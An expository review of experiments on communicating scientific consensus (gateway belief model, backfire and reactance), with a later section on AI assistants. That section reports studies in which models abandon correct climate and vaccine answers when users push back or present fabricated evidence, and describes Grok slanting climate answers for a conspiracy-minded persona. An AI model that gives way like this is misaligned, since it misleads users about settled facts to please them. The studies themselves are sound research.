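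These messages are much like a sentence an assistant might include in an answer. But many of the researchers wanted to know whether a campaign could win support for climate policy, which an assistant should not try to do. For an assistant, the relevant outcome is whether people end up with a more accurate idea of what experts think and of the facts.

### The gateway belief model

Most of this research tests or disputes the gateway belief model, which *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) sets out in four steps. Someone who thinks climate scientists are divided reads that 97% of them agree, and raises their estimate of the agreement. Because people tend to treat agreement among experts as evidence that the experts are right, the person becomes more convinced that the climate is changing and that humans are the cause.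 Those beliefs increase worry, and the beliefs and worry together increase support for action on climate change. Perceived consensus is the "gateway" because the message is supposed to affect the later steps by first changing this perception.

To test the model, van der Linden and colleagues asked 1,104 Americans the same questions before and after showing them either the 97% message or unrelated material. Ten groups saw versions of the message, including plain text, pie charts and metaphors. A control group saw the unrelated material, such as an article about a Star Wars cartoon. The message raised people's estimates of the consensus by 12.8 percentage points compared with the control group.

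The effects at the later steps were much smaller. On scales from 0 to 100, each extra point of perceived consensus was associated with 0.12 of a point more belief that the climate is changing, 0.15 of a point more belief in human causes and 0.07 of a point more worry. Each point of belief in climate change added 0.07 of a point of worry, and each point of belief in human causes added 0.13. Support for action rose by 0.08 of a point for each point of either belief and by 0.19 for each point of worry. Even if the model is exactly right, then, the 12.8-point rise in perceived consensus leads to about 1.5 points more belief that the climate is changing, 1.9 points more belief in human causes, 1.3 points more worry and only half a point more support for action.

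In *The Gateway Belief Model*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019) repeated the experiment with 6,301 Americans, half of whom saw the message. To disguise the purpose, they also asked about drunk driving and the Apple Watch, and told people that the computer had picked the message at random from a large database. The table shows how much more answers changed among people who saw the message than among those who didn't.

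| Question | Extra change after the message | Reported effect size | Effect size using the spread of people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of climate scientists who agree (0–100) | 16.2 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Is global warming happening? (1–7) | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Do humans cause it? (1–7) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| How worried are you? (1–7) | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Should people do more about it? (1–7) | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

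The last column shows recalculated effect sizes. The reported ones divide each difference by how much people's *changes* varied. That is a legitimate choice, but it makes the effects look larger, because people's answers differ from each other far more than any one person's answers change within a single survey. Dividing by the spread of the answers instead roughly halves the effects on belief and worry, and brings them close to what other researchers have found by comparing people only after the message.

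### Kahan's criticism and the reply

Dan Kahan, whose work on group identity suggests that facts alone won't settle such disputes, reanalysed the 2015 data in *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* (2017). He pointed out that the original paper never reported whether people who saw the message ended up believing more in climate change, or supporting more action, than people who didn't. Its before-and-after averages for those questions combined the two groups. When Kahan separated them, the groups' final answers differed by 1.3 points out of 100 on whether the climate is changing and by 2.5 points on support for action, differences that could easily be due to chance.

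Kahan also argued that the later steps of the model were only correlations. The researchers had randomly assigned who saw the message, but not who became more worried. Someone who grew more worried during the survey for any reason, perhaps just from thinking about the subject twice, might also have become more supportive of action, and this would have appeared in the model as support for the chain. Even the first step is open to doubt, because nearly a third of people who read that 97% of scientists agree gave exactly 97% as their own estimate, and some of them may only have been repeating the number they had just read.

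In *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach replied that Kahan had used a weak test. Comparing how much each person changed is more sensitive than comparing final answers, and by that measure the message did increase worry and belief in human causes. They blamed the weaker results on unequal group sizes, since 989 people saw a message and only 115 were in the comparison group. They also argued that a message can affect support through intermediate steps even when its overall effect on support is too small to detect. By then they had the results from 6,301 people, which showed a small effect on every question.

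Kahan was right that the 2015 paper claimed more than its data could show. The larger experiment answers the main complaint by showing that the message itself changes beliefs slightly. It doesn't answer the point about the later steps, because nobody has randomly assigned people to be worried. Kahan accepted that the public regards scientific consensus as a good guide to policy, and never claimed that people ignore experts. The dispute is over whether announcing the consensus does much good, which depends more on the size of the effect than on the proposed sequence of steps.

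### Results from 43 experiments and 27 countries

*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022) pooled 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. Compared with control groups, a single message about the scientific consensus increased perceived consensus by 0.55 standard deviations (Hedges' g) and belief in the scientific facts by 0.12.

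Consensus messages teach people what experts think much better than they persuade people to agree. The effect on agreement is g = 0.12, which means that if half of the people who hadn't seen a message were convinced of some fact, about 55% of those who had seen it would be. The effect on knowing what experts think is g = 0.55, which would correspond to a rise from 50% to about 71%.

The effects were very similar for climate change and genetically modified food, so it seems to make little difference which political side dislikes the consensus. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues had too few experiments on vaccination to draw a conclusion about it.

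Most of the early experiments took place in the United States. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov and colleagues, 2024) recruited 10,527 people online in July and August 2023, in countries including Argentina and Tunisia. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Another read the same message plus the statement that 88% of climate scientists call climate change a crisis. The rest read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing twice a day. This message also used 97% because people's guesses tend to drift towards a number they have just seen, and all three groups needed to see the same one.

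The plain climate message had an effect size of 0.47 on perceived consensus, 0.10 on belief in human causes, 0.06 on belief that the climate is changing and 0.05 on worry. The effect on support for public action was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. Adding the line about a crisis made no difference to belief, worry or support. People already had a fairly accurate idea of how many scientists would use the word "crisis", and 88% may also have sounded less impressive after 97%.

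The participants were not typical of their countries. Two thirds had degrees, and on average they already estimated the consensus at 85%, so their estimates needed less correcting than the general public's would have. The samples ranged from 634 people in Germany to nine in Lebanon, so the study can't show in which countries such messages work best.

On average, right-leaning people and people who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates more than others did, because they started with lower estimates. Većkalov and colleagues add that if a left-leaning and a right-leaning person both start at 75%, the left-leaning one will probably move further. Both results can be true, and reporting only one could make conservatives look either unusually open or unusually closed to the message. *Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) cites less encouraging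 international evidence, a study of about 60 countries in which consensus messages worked among liberals but not among other groups.

### Vaccines, modified food and nuclear power

The most impressive result comes from a Czech study, *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022), which measured what people did as well as what they said. In February 2021, the researchers surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors and found that 90% intended to get vaccinated or already had been, and 89% trusted the approved vaccines. Only 24% of the doctors they contacted replied, but later records showed that 88% of Czech doctors did get vaccinated. The public underestimated doctors' support for the vaccine. In a sample of 2,101 adults, the average guess was that 57% of doctors wanted it, and the most common guess was 50%.

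In March 2021 Bartoš and colleagues showed half of these adults three charts of the doctors' answers, then followed everyone until the end of November. Two weeks later, people who had seen the charts estimated doctors' support to be 5 or 6 percentage points higher than the comparison group did. From July, when any adult could get a vaccine, they were also 3.5 to 4.4 points more likely to have had one. Between 70% and 75% of the comparison group got vaccinated in that period, so the charts reduced the number of unvaccinated people by roughly 13% to 16%. Most of the effect came from people who had underestimated the doctors' support and had not planned to get vaccinated. The researchers checked many of the answers against official vaccination certificates and found that people who had seen the charts weren't over-reporting their vaccinations.

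This is a large effect for three charts, particularly since two weeks later people had corrected only about a fifth of their original error. Vaccination may be easier to influence than a belief about the climate, because it is a single decision, many people were undecided, and a doctor who takes a vaccine is giving much more direct advice than a scientist who agrees with a statement. The result also lasted partly because vaccination can't be undone. But people who had seen the charts were still about 4 points more likely in September and November to want a booster, so some of the change in attitude lasted too.

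Other experiments on vaccines have had mixed results. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* (2015) found that, in a small, unrepresentative American sample, a message about medical agreement improved attitudes to vaccination and reduced belief in a link with autism. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* (2024) found that people who thought more medical scientists agreed were more supportive of vaccination, but that telling people about the agreement did not increase their support. The message was about whether scientists believed Covid-19 vaccines were safe, and most people had probably made up their minds by then, whereas in early 2021 hardly any Czechs outside the priority groups had yet had to decide.

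*When experts matter* (Lyons, Mérola and colleagues, 2023, *Public Understanding of Science*) reports an experiment that tested different versions of a consensus message about vaccines and genetically modified food on a national sample of 5,087 people in Spain. No version changed what people believed about vaccines. On modified food, the message increased both perceived consensus and belief that the food is safe, and reduced support for a ban. False beliefs about modified food were especially common in the sample, so the message had more to correct. People inclined to believe conspiracy theories were more doubtful about the food, but they responded to the message about as much as others did. Stating a higher level of agreement didn't consistently work better, so an assistant probably gains little by choosing the highest of several accurate figures.

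Kerr and Wilson (2018), in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, found that messages about the scientific consensus on genetically modified food and on climate change worked in much the same way on psychology students. On both topics, students who raised their estimates of the consensus also came to agree with it more.

In a 2026 experiment with about 1,600 Americans, some participants read that 65% of scientists support expanding nuclear energy, while others read a figure for supporters of one political party. Those who read about scientists raised their estimates of scientists' support by about 9 points more than the others did. But the analysis linked this correction to slightly less favourable views of nuclear power, the opposite of what the gateway belief model predicts. More conservative people raised their estimates less, even though Republicans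 like nuclear power more than Democrats do.

That result is weak evidence that the message backfired. Every group saw a message, so nobody knows what participants would have thought without one. Anyone who had guessed that 80% of scientists were in favour would also have learned that support was lower than they thought. More importantly, the 65% figure isn't a consensus on a question of fact, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to the settled comparison with coal.

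### What people infer about the scientists

When people learn that nearly all the scientists in a field agree, they may conclude that the scientists are competent or that they are colluding. Both explanations are reasonable to consider, because either can produce near-unanimity.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a claim is true and a 20% chance that the field is "captured", meaning that its members would all endorse the claim whatever the evidence. Suppose an honest field would reach near-unanimity 60% of the time if the claim were true and 2% of the time if it were false. After learning that 97% of the field agrees, this person should think the claim is 76% likely to be true, but should also raise their estimate of the chance that the field is captured from 20% to 45%. Someone who was initially 60% sure that the field was captured should move only from 50% to 58% on the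 claim, and should become 83% sure that the field is captured.

Telling a person about a consensus can make them both more convinced and more suspicious. It should make a rational person *less* convinced only if they think scientists are more likely to agree on a claim when it is false, for instance because they expect scientists to back each other up when they have something to hide. Some people do think this, but it is much less common than ordinary distrust.

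Orchinik and colleagues looked for these inferences in a nationally representative survey of 2,545 Americans. They asked people to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans are causing climate change, and to say at each level how likely this was and how skilled and biased the scientists were. In the group that got no other information, belief in human-caused climate change rose by 0.24 points for each extra point of consensus. The perceived skill of the scientists who agreed rose by 0.15 points and their perceived bias by 0.11 points, much as in the calculation above. Changes in what people thought of scientists accounted for 45% of the total effect on belief, but 40% and 9% in two further samples, so the size of this share is uncertain.

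Individual responses varied a good deal. When the stated consensus rose from 50% to 99%, about a quarter of people lowered their belief in climate change. When it rose from 97% to 99%, 54% did. Much of this is probably noise, because people answering the same question five times on a 100-point scale will rarely give perfectly consistent answers, though some may well find 99% implausibly high. The consensus levels were also hypothetical, and people asked to compare five of them may think harder about what agreement means than people who read one real figure.

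The experiment also tested a remedy by having some people first read a paragraph about the long history and foundations of climate science. At any given level of consensus, they rated the scientists who agreed as about 2 points more skilled and were about 2.4 points more convinced that humans are changing the climate. A paragraph about how scientific institutions limit bias had a less certain effect on belief, and neither paragraph did much to change people's ratings of the scientists' bias. The gains are small, but they suggest that an assistant should add a sentence on how the experts know when it reports how many agree.

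### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

For much of the 2010s, many people worried that correcting a political falsehood would make its believers cling to it more tightly. This backfire effect became well known through a 2010 paper by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. In their first experiment, 130 students read a mock news story in which President George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq. For some students, the story also reported an official finding that Iraq had not had stockpiles of banned weapons when the war began. Among conservatives, about a third of those who saw no correction agreed that Iraq had had such weapons, compared with about two thirds of those who saw the correction.

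Even the original paper's results were mixed. In a second experiment, with different wording, the correction about Iraq's weapons no longer backfired among conservatives, but a correction of the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue did backfire. A correction about Bush's policy on stem cell research didn't shift liberals' beliefs in either direction. All these results came from small groups of students, and only a fraction of each group was conservative.

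Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tried to produce the effect on a much larger scale. In work published in 2019, they gave more than 10,100 people corrections on 52 issues, many involving statements by leading politicians of both parties. They chose polarised issues where backfire seemed most likely, and found it on none of them. An earlier version of their paper had reported one exception, again on Iraq's weapons, but it disappeared when they asked a simpler question. On average people moved towards the facts, though they often moved less when the facts reflected badly on their own side.

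Later reviews mostly agreed with Wood and Porter. In 2020 Briony Swire-Thompson, Joseph DeGutis and David Lazer argued that many apparent backfires rested on single questions that measured belief unreliably. A person who ticks 3 one day and 4 the next may not have changed their mind. Nyhan accepted in 2021 that backfire was extremely rare, and suggested that political falsehoods survive because the benefits of corrections fade and because politicians and the media keep repeating the falsehoods. Reifler worked on the Spanish experiment in which consensus messages improved beliefs about modified food.

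Kahan cites two studies in which consensus messages backfired in some groups. In a 2016 experiment by John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky, the message reduced belief in human-caused warming among Americans with strong free-market views. In their reply to Kahan, van der Linden and colleagues pointed out that Cook and Lewandowsky later failed to find this in a larger American sample, where the message partly cancelled the influence of free-market views. The other study, by Toby Bolsen and James Druckman, found a backfire among politically knowledgeable Republicans, but it also found that every partisan group raised its estimate of the consensus. Researchers who divide people by party, knowledge and worldview will make many comparisons, and a few of them will show a backfire by chance.

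### Backfire, no effect, fading and resentment

People often use "backfire" for any disappointing result. The table gives invented scores to show how four outcomes differ. It assumes that people who see no message rate their belief in some fact at 60 out of 100 on average.

| Outcome | Belief just after the message | Belief six months later | Feelings about the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backfire | 55 | 55 | Any |
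| No effect | 60 | 60 | Neutral |
| Fading effect | 65 | 60 | Neutral |
| Resentment of the messenger | 61 | 61 | Irritated |

If the goal is for users to hold accurate beliefs, only the first outcome would be a reason for an assistant not to mention a consensus. If a message has no effect, or an effect that fades, the user is no worse informed than before. Resentment may matter for other reasons, such as making the user less likely to come back.

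There is evidence that telling people about a consensus can provoke what psychologists call "reactance", the anger and mental arguing back that people experience when they feel someone is trying to persuade them. *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) describes the dispute over this evidence. A 2019 study found that climate sceptics, especially Republicans and independents, reported more reactance after a consensus message, and that those who felt it were less supportive of climate policy. Van der Linden and colleagues disputed this, although in their data conservatives found the message more manipulative than liberals did. A 2021 study that compared both sides' methods again found reactance, mainly among Republicans.

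None of these studies showed whether the annoyed people ended up believing less than they would have without the message. To find out, Rode and colleagues combined 20 American experiments with a total of 19,200 participants. The average effect of a consensus message on climate attitudes was g = 0.09. It was 0.11 for liberals, 0.08 for moderates and 0.06 for conservatives. This means the average conservative who saw the message ranked above about 52% of conservatives who hadn't, and the average liberal who saw it ranked above about 54% of liberals who hadn't.

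The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, and the effect on conservatives narrowly missed statistical significance. Rode and colleagues had only 20 experiments, too few to detect a modest difference reliably. They estimated that the true effect on conservatives in a new experiment could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.06 to 0.19, so a small backfire is possible in some settings, but a substantial one looks very unlikely. Other kinds of climate message, such as appeals to emotion or morality, had about the same effect on conservatives, so their weak response isn't specific to consensus messages.

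Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach suggest why resentment need not lead to backfire. Accepting that most climate scientists hold a certain view doesn't require people to give up their politics. A conservative can believe the 97% figure, dislike the people who keep quoting it and still oppose a carbon tax. This is a reason for an assistant to report the agreement as a fact about experts, without suggesting that a decent person would therefore support some policy.

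The fading of these effects has had less attention than backfire and may be a bigger problem. Kahan describes an experiment by Tatyana Deryugina and Olga Shurchkov in which people became more convinced of human-caused climate change right after reading about the consensus. Six months later, their beliefs no longer differed significantly from their original ones. Većkalov and colleagues cite several studies in which people still estimated the consensus more accurately days or weeks later. Together with the Czech results, this suggests that people may remember roughly what experts think for some time, but that the effect on their own beliefs lasts only if they make a decision soon or the message is reinforced.

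### What one message cannot show about many

Nearly all these experiments showed people a single message. A person who uses an assistant every day might read hundreds of times, on dozens of subjects, that experts agree. The 2015 paper on the gateway belief model recommended repeated exposure to the climate message but tested only one exposure. Bartoš and colleagues left it to future research to test whether repeating their charts would help.

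If repeated messages work only by correcting perceived consensus, their benefits are limited. In the experiment with 6,301 people, the average estimate was 67%, 30 points below the figure in the message, and one message closed about 16 of those points. If each later message closed the same share of what remained, a second would add about 7 points and a third about 3, and all the later messages together would add less than the first. If belief moved in proportion to perceived consensus, endless repetition would raise an effect of 0.12 to roughly 0.22. The average person who had seen the message that often would then rank above about 59% of those who had never seen it. Consistent with this, people in the 27-country experiment who already knew the 97% figure learned less from reading it again.

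Repetition might do more than this when people also hear the opposite. In *The gateway (mis)belief model*, Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025) reanalysed two studies with 207 and 755 Americans, and found that climate misinformation lowered perceived consensus, which in turn lowered support for action. Changing perceived consensus can therefore reduce support as well as increase it. Someone who watches a sceptical video every week may need regular reminders just to keep an accurate estimate of the consensus. Većkalov and colleagues mention a study in which a second consensus message helped people who had come across conflicting claims since the first.

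Repetition might also do harm that a single message doesn't reveal, since mild irritation at one sentence could turn into dislike by the fiftieth. In the 27-country experiment, slightly fewer people quit the survey right after reading about climate scientists than right after reading about dentists. That is reassuring about a single message, but quitting a survey that typically took about six minutes is very different from deciding after several months that an assistant preaches.

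An assistant's record on one subject may also affect how people take its statements about another. If a user finds that it exaggerated one consensus, they may discount the overwhelming consensus it reported earlier on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines. The experiments can't detect this effect because each message was accurate, or at least nobody exposed it as wrong during the survey. They also can't show what happens when nearly everyone in a town gets the same message and talks about it, since the researchers compared individuals whose friends mostly hadn't seen the message.

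In these experiments, people read a fixed sentence that they hadn't asked for and couldn't argue with. A user of an assistant has usually asked the question and can demand the evidence, so studies of persuasion by chatbots are a better guide to the effects of that exchange. To learn about the effects of repetition, a developer could randomly vary how often an assistant mentions expert agreement to consenting users over six months or a year. The developer would have to measure users' beliefs on several subjects, their trust in the assistant, and how many had stopped using it. At least one question would have to be one on which experts disagree, to test whether people who often hear that experts agree start to assume that they always do.

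## What assistants do with a consensus and what users take from it

A user who doubts a consensus can argue with an assistant, and the assistant may change its answer. Researchers call it sycophancy when an assistant tells users what they seem to want to hear instead of what the evidence supports. An answer can be sycophantic without agreeing with the user outright. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives an example in which a user has read that vaccines cause autism and asks for the mechanism. The sycophantic reply mentions "various theories" and calls the science "complex and still debated", without stating what scientists have concluded. A better reply tells the user that scientists strongly reject the link and that the original study was fraudulent, then offers to explain why the claim fails.

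Two tests published in 2026 reached nearly opposite conclusions about how readily models retreat in this way on settled science.

### Three small models and a sceptical user

Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether a user's doubts push models towards false balance. The study used three small models that anyone can download (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) and questions about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some questions asked about facts, such as whether human activity has caused most of the warming since 1950, and others stated a popular myth as the user's own opinion. Cheon worded each question in five ways and had the user sound neutral, worried, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. The paper reports 135,000 answers in total, but its breakdown multiplies out to 202,500.

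A judge graded the answers from 0 to 3, but nearly all of them scored so high that the grades hardly varied. Cheon therefore relied mostly on counting phrases that assert the consensus, hedge, or treat two sides as comparable. When a user asking about the climate was strongly sceptical, Llama's rate of assertive phrases nearly tripled, from 0.066 to 0.185. Qwen's rose by 0.054, with a softer tone, and Mistral's by only 0.002. A worried user had almost no effect on any of the models. None of the models fell back on false balance.

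Counting phrases is a crude way to measure a position, since a model could write "scientists agree" more often without being any clearer. To check the result, Cheon had a separate judge compare Llama's answers to neutral and strongly sceptical versions of the same question. The judge found the answer to the sceptic more assertive in 63.6% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Llama did become more assertive with sceptics, but often not by enough for readers to notice.

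The models also differed internally. Cheon trained simple classifiers to classify the user as neutral or strongly sceptical from the model's internal activity alone. They were right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral kept its position because the user's scepticism hardly registered in its internal activity, which gives little assurance that it would do the same with a more insistent user.

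Cheon then ran five-turn conversations about the climate, in which the user grew steadily more sceptical and ended up alleging a conspiracy. Mistral became more assertive and Qwen less so. Llama's average score barely moved, from 2.63 to 2.54 on what appears to be a scale up to 3, but this average combines two larger, opposite changes. Llama's rebuttals of myths strengthened by 0.50, while its statements of fact weakened by 0.38, which would have left a user who kept arguing with a vaguer account of what is true. These figures are rough because Cheon used only a modest number of questions here.

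In single exchanges, strong scepticism made Llama rebut climate myths more assertively (by 0.133) but vaccine myths less assertively (by 0.050). Its statements of fact about vaccines still became somewhat more assertive, so the net effect on its vaccine answers was close to zero. Qwen was about equally firm in stating the facts on both subjects. A developer who had tested only climate questions would have missed Llama's weakness on vaccines, where a bad answer is most likely to hurt someone.

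Cheon leaves open whether leading models behave in the same way, and there are reasons to doubt it. These three models have roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and date from 2024 or earlier. Leading assistants are far larger, have more knowledge to draw on, and can often look up evidence when a user objects. These advantages don't necessarily make them firmer. Cheon cites earlier research suggesting that larger models, and models with more training to follow instructions, can be more likely to agree with users. A larger model is probably also better at inferring a user's views from slight hints, which it must do before it can flatter the user.

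### Fifteen models under repeated challenge

UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and University College London published much less reassuring results in November 2026. They tested up to 33 leading models in 13 languages, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a story from the UN's own news service. The best models correctly answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style climate questions. The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 of the models, first by disagreeing, then by claiming expertise and presenting fabricated evidence. All 15 gave way, and some even denied that carbon dioxide is the chief cause of global warming.

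Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under this pressure. Roughly eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first objection. If about a third of the correct answers changed in all, roughly a quarter changed at the first objection and about two thirds held through the whole sequence of objections. Even a quarter is a lot, because a user who only replies "I don't think that's right" has offered no evidence. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, goes further than the UN's account and describes every model as ending up confirming false statements.

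Other results from the same project bear on whether assistants can weigh evidence for themselves. When asked whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim, even the strongest models were right only 71% to 77% of the time. When asked whether the cut from combining two climate policies would be larger than, smaller than or equal to the sum of their separate cuts, the models averaged 33.8%, about what guessing would give. Accuracy also varied by language, averaging 88.6% in English and 78.3% in Swahili, so the models gave nearly twice as many wrong answers in Swahili.

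### Why the two tests disagree

The tests used different questions and models, but how the user disagreed probably matters most. Cheon's sceptics voiced their doubts while asking a question, whereas the UNESCO researchers objected to an answer the model had already given. Doubts that come with a question show what the user believes, but an objection to an answer suggests that the model has made a mistake, and models do make mistakes. Models are also trained on people's ratings of their answers, and raters partly reward agreeableness.

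The pressure also grew in different ways, with Cheon's user becoming more conspiratorial and the UNESCO researchers more authoritative. A model may well resist a conspiracy theorist more easily than someone who calmly claims to be a climatologist and presents data. New data are often a good reason to change an answer, and a model can't always detect fake data.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tries to separate these explanations by testing four leading models, including Claude Opus 5. It takes questions that the models answer correctly, adds a statement endorsing a wrong answer, and varies who makes the statement. If a statement from another source changes answers as often as one from the user, the changes come more from credulity than from a tendency to please the user, and training the model to resist pressure from users would fix only part of the problem.

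Each test also has limits. Phrase counts can register a change of tone even when the answer stays correct, and a right-or-wrong score doesn't register an answer that becomes vague but not false. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) criticises tests that record only whether a model changed its answer, because they give the same mark to a model that keeps its answer but apologises for it as to one that keeps it without apologising.

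The same paper cites a 2024 finding that models reversed about 46% of their answers when a user asked "are you sure?", while accuracy fell by 17% on average. Given those figures, at least three in ten of the reversed answers must have been wrong to begin with. An assistant that never changed its answers would have kept all of those mistakes, yet it would have scored perfectly on the UNESCO researchers' test, which challenged only correct answers. A better test would also include sound objections to wrong answers, so that a model could pass only by telling good objections from bad ones.

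The disagreement narrows in long conversations. By the fifth turn of Cheon's long conversations, Llama's statements of fact and Qwen's answers overall had weakened, though neither model's answers had weakened in single exchanges about the climate. The UNESCO results are a better guide to leading assistants, because they come from tests of leading models and because people who disagree with an assistant usually do so after reading its answer.

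Some climate sceptics want models to be easier to persuade. A writer at Climate Etc. describes changing a chatbot's position by giving it alternative sources. Frustrated that the change could only be temporary, the writer suggests using the US government's buying power to change what models "know" about the climate. The writer presents the chatbot's shift as a success, but if models also give way to evidence that researchers have made up, readers can't infer much from a chatbot's concession about how good the sources were.

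### Grok's climate answers

A developer can also tilt an assistant's answers before any user applies pressure. In 2025 the climate scientist Andrew Dessler asked Grok 3 whether climate change is an urgent threat to the planet. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports that Grok acknowledged the risks US government scientists had found, but set them against the claims of people who play the risks down. When a journalist asked the same question, Grok called climate change a serious threat but added that "its immediacy depends on perspective, geography, and timeframe". ChatGPT and Gemini both answered yes.

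This question was a poor test because whether a threat is "urgent" depends partly on how much risk someone will accept, and hardly anyone thinks the planet itself is in danger. On a third attempt, Grok replied that the planet would endure and that the most immediate risks were to human systems and vulnerable species, a view many scientists would accept. ChatGPT's answer included a policy judgment, that urgent action is required, but nobody in the article objected to it.

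Grok did worse on settled matters. Théo Alves Da Costa, president of the French non-profit Data for Good, found that it made misleading claims about 10% of the time, including old arguments about solar cycles and natural variability. He found that no other major model did so. Dessler had not seen earlier versions of Grok promote such views. Grok's response to the journalist was that xAI's efforts to make it politically neutral could have amplified minority opinions. That may be correct, but a chatbot's account of its own training is weak evidence, and xAI did not comment.

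A later test examined whether chatbots adjust their answers to the user. For *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025), investigators from the campaign group Global Witness posed as two users, one with conventional scientific beliefs and one drawn to conspiracy theories. Neither mentioned any belief about the climate. According to Common Dreams (2025), Grok told the second user that the UN climate talks in Brazil were "another big, expensive show for the global elite" and offered ways to be more inflammatory on social media. The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* reports that ChatGPT's answers also differed between the two users, while Meta AI's barely changed.

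Calling a summit an expensive show is an opinion, and less serious than getting the cause of global warming wrong. But the user hadn't asked for a slanted answer, and under OpenAI's rules, its models shouldn't infer that someone wants one. Timoneda found that five of six assistants kept the same position on climate change for every user, which suggests that their core answers are steadier than the commentary around them. The results for Grok 3 are also out of date, since xAI introduced its successor in July 2025. Zeke Hausfather found Grok mostly accurate on the climate that November.

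### Learning political facts from AI or from a search engine

Tests of what assistants write don't show what people believe afterwards. For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 people in the UK how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Each person then researched two of the four subjects with a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated the statements again. The other two subjects served as a comparison.

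Researching a subject made people better at telling true statements from false ones, and chatbots helped about as much as search engines did. In the statistical model, research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26. Using a chatbot instead of search added 0.02, with a margin from −0.09 to 0.13, so chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective. Chatbot users finished both research tasks in about 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search users.

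People's opinions also shifted after they researched a subject. They agreed more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones, by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or the web. The shift could reflect a slant that chatbots share with the web, as conservatives might argue, or the effect of learning the facts, as progressives might. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it found no sign that chatbots added a slant of their own.

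In another experiment, with 1,711 people, researchers instructed GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither version changed what people learned, compared with ordinary GPT-4o. This is a little surprising, because models have been persuasive in other experiments. It may be because a chatbot can argue for a side using accurate facts, which would leave the user's factual beliefs intact. All these models are now old, and the conversations were short.

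### AI conversations and deliberative polls

Policy questions may have no expert consensus to compare an assistant's answer with. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as the standard instead. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens state their views, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question competing experts and then state their views again. If talking to an assistant moves people's views in the same direction as the poll did, that is some evidence that the assistant is informing them rather than manipulating them.

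Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans to talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and how chatbots should behave. The rest talked about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of the participants who had them said the conversation had changed their views.

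People's opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls. The travel group showed no such pattern, so the discussion of policy seems to have caused the movement. But the polls had also shrunk the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the AI conversations left it practically unchanged.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that sycophancy may explain this, since a chatbot may tell people what they want to hear more often than fellow citizens with opposing views would. The difference may also arise because a Republican in a deliberative poll meets actual Democrats and may come to think better of them, which no conversation with software can reproduce.

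The six models, including Grok 4, had very similar effects. But only about 43 people discussed each subject with each model, so the experiment could easily have missed modest differences. Matching a deliberative poll also doesn't prove that a model was accurate. The people who choose a poll's briefing material may leave out an important fact, and a chatbot that included it might move users in the opposite direction from the poll.

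### Tailored evidence and bare statements of agreement

An assistant can address the particular reason someone disagrees with a consensus, whereas a consensus message is the same for everyone. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment in *Science* in which a language model talked with people about a conspiracy theory they believed and gave them evidence against it. The conversations durably reduced their belief. Many psychologists had thought that evidence couldn't change such beliefs because they met emotional needs.

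*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reviews later research. Matthew Hornsey and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models could also reduce scepticism about science. But a 2024 experiment by Matthew DeVerna and colleagues found that fact checks from ChatGPT did not necessarily help people judge which headlines were accurate. ChatGPT labelled only 15% of the true headlines as true, so people had little to gain by listening to it.

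To learn whether a conversation does more than a bare statement that experts agree, researchers would have to test both on the same claim with similar people. The experiments on political knowledge and policy proposals did not do this, nor did the headline experiments by He and colleagues.

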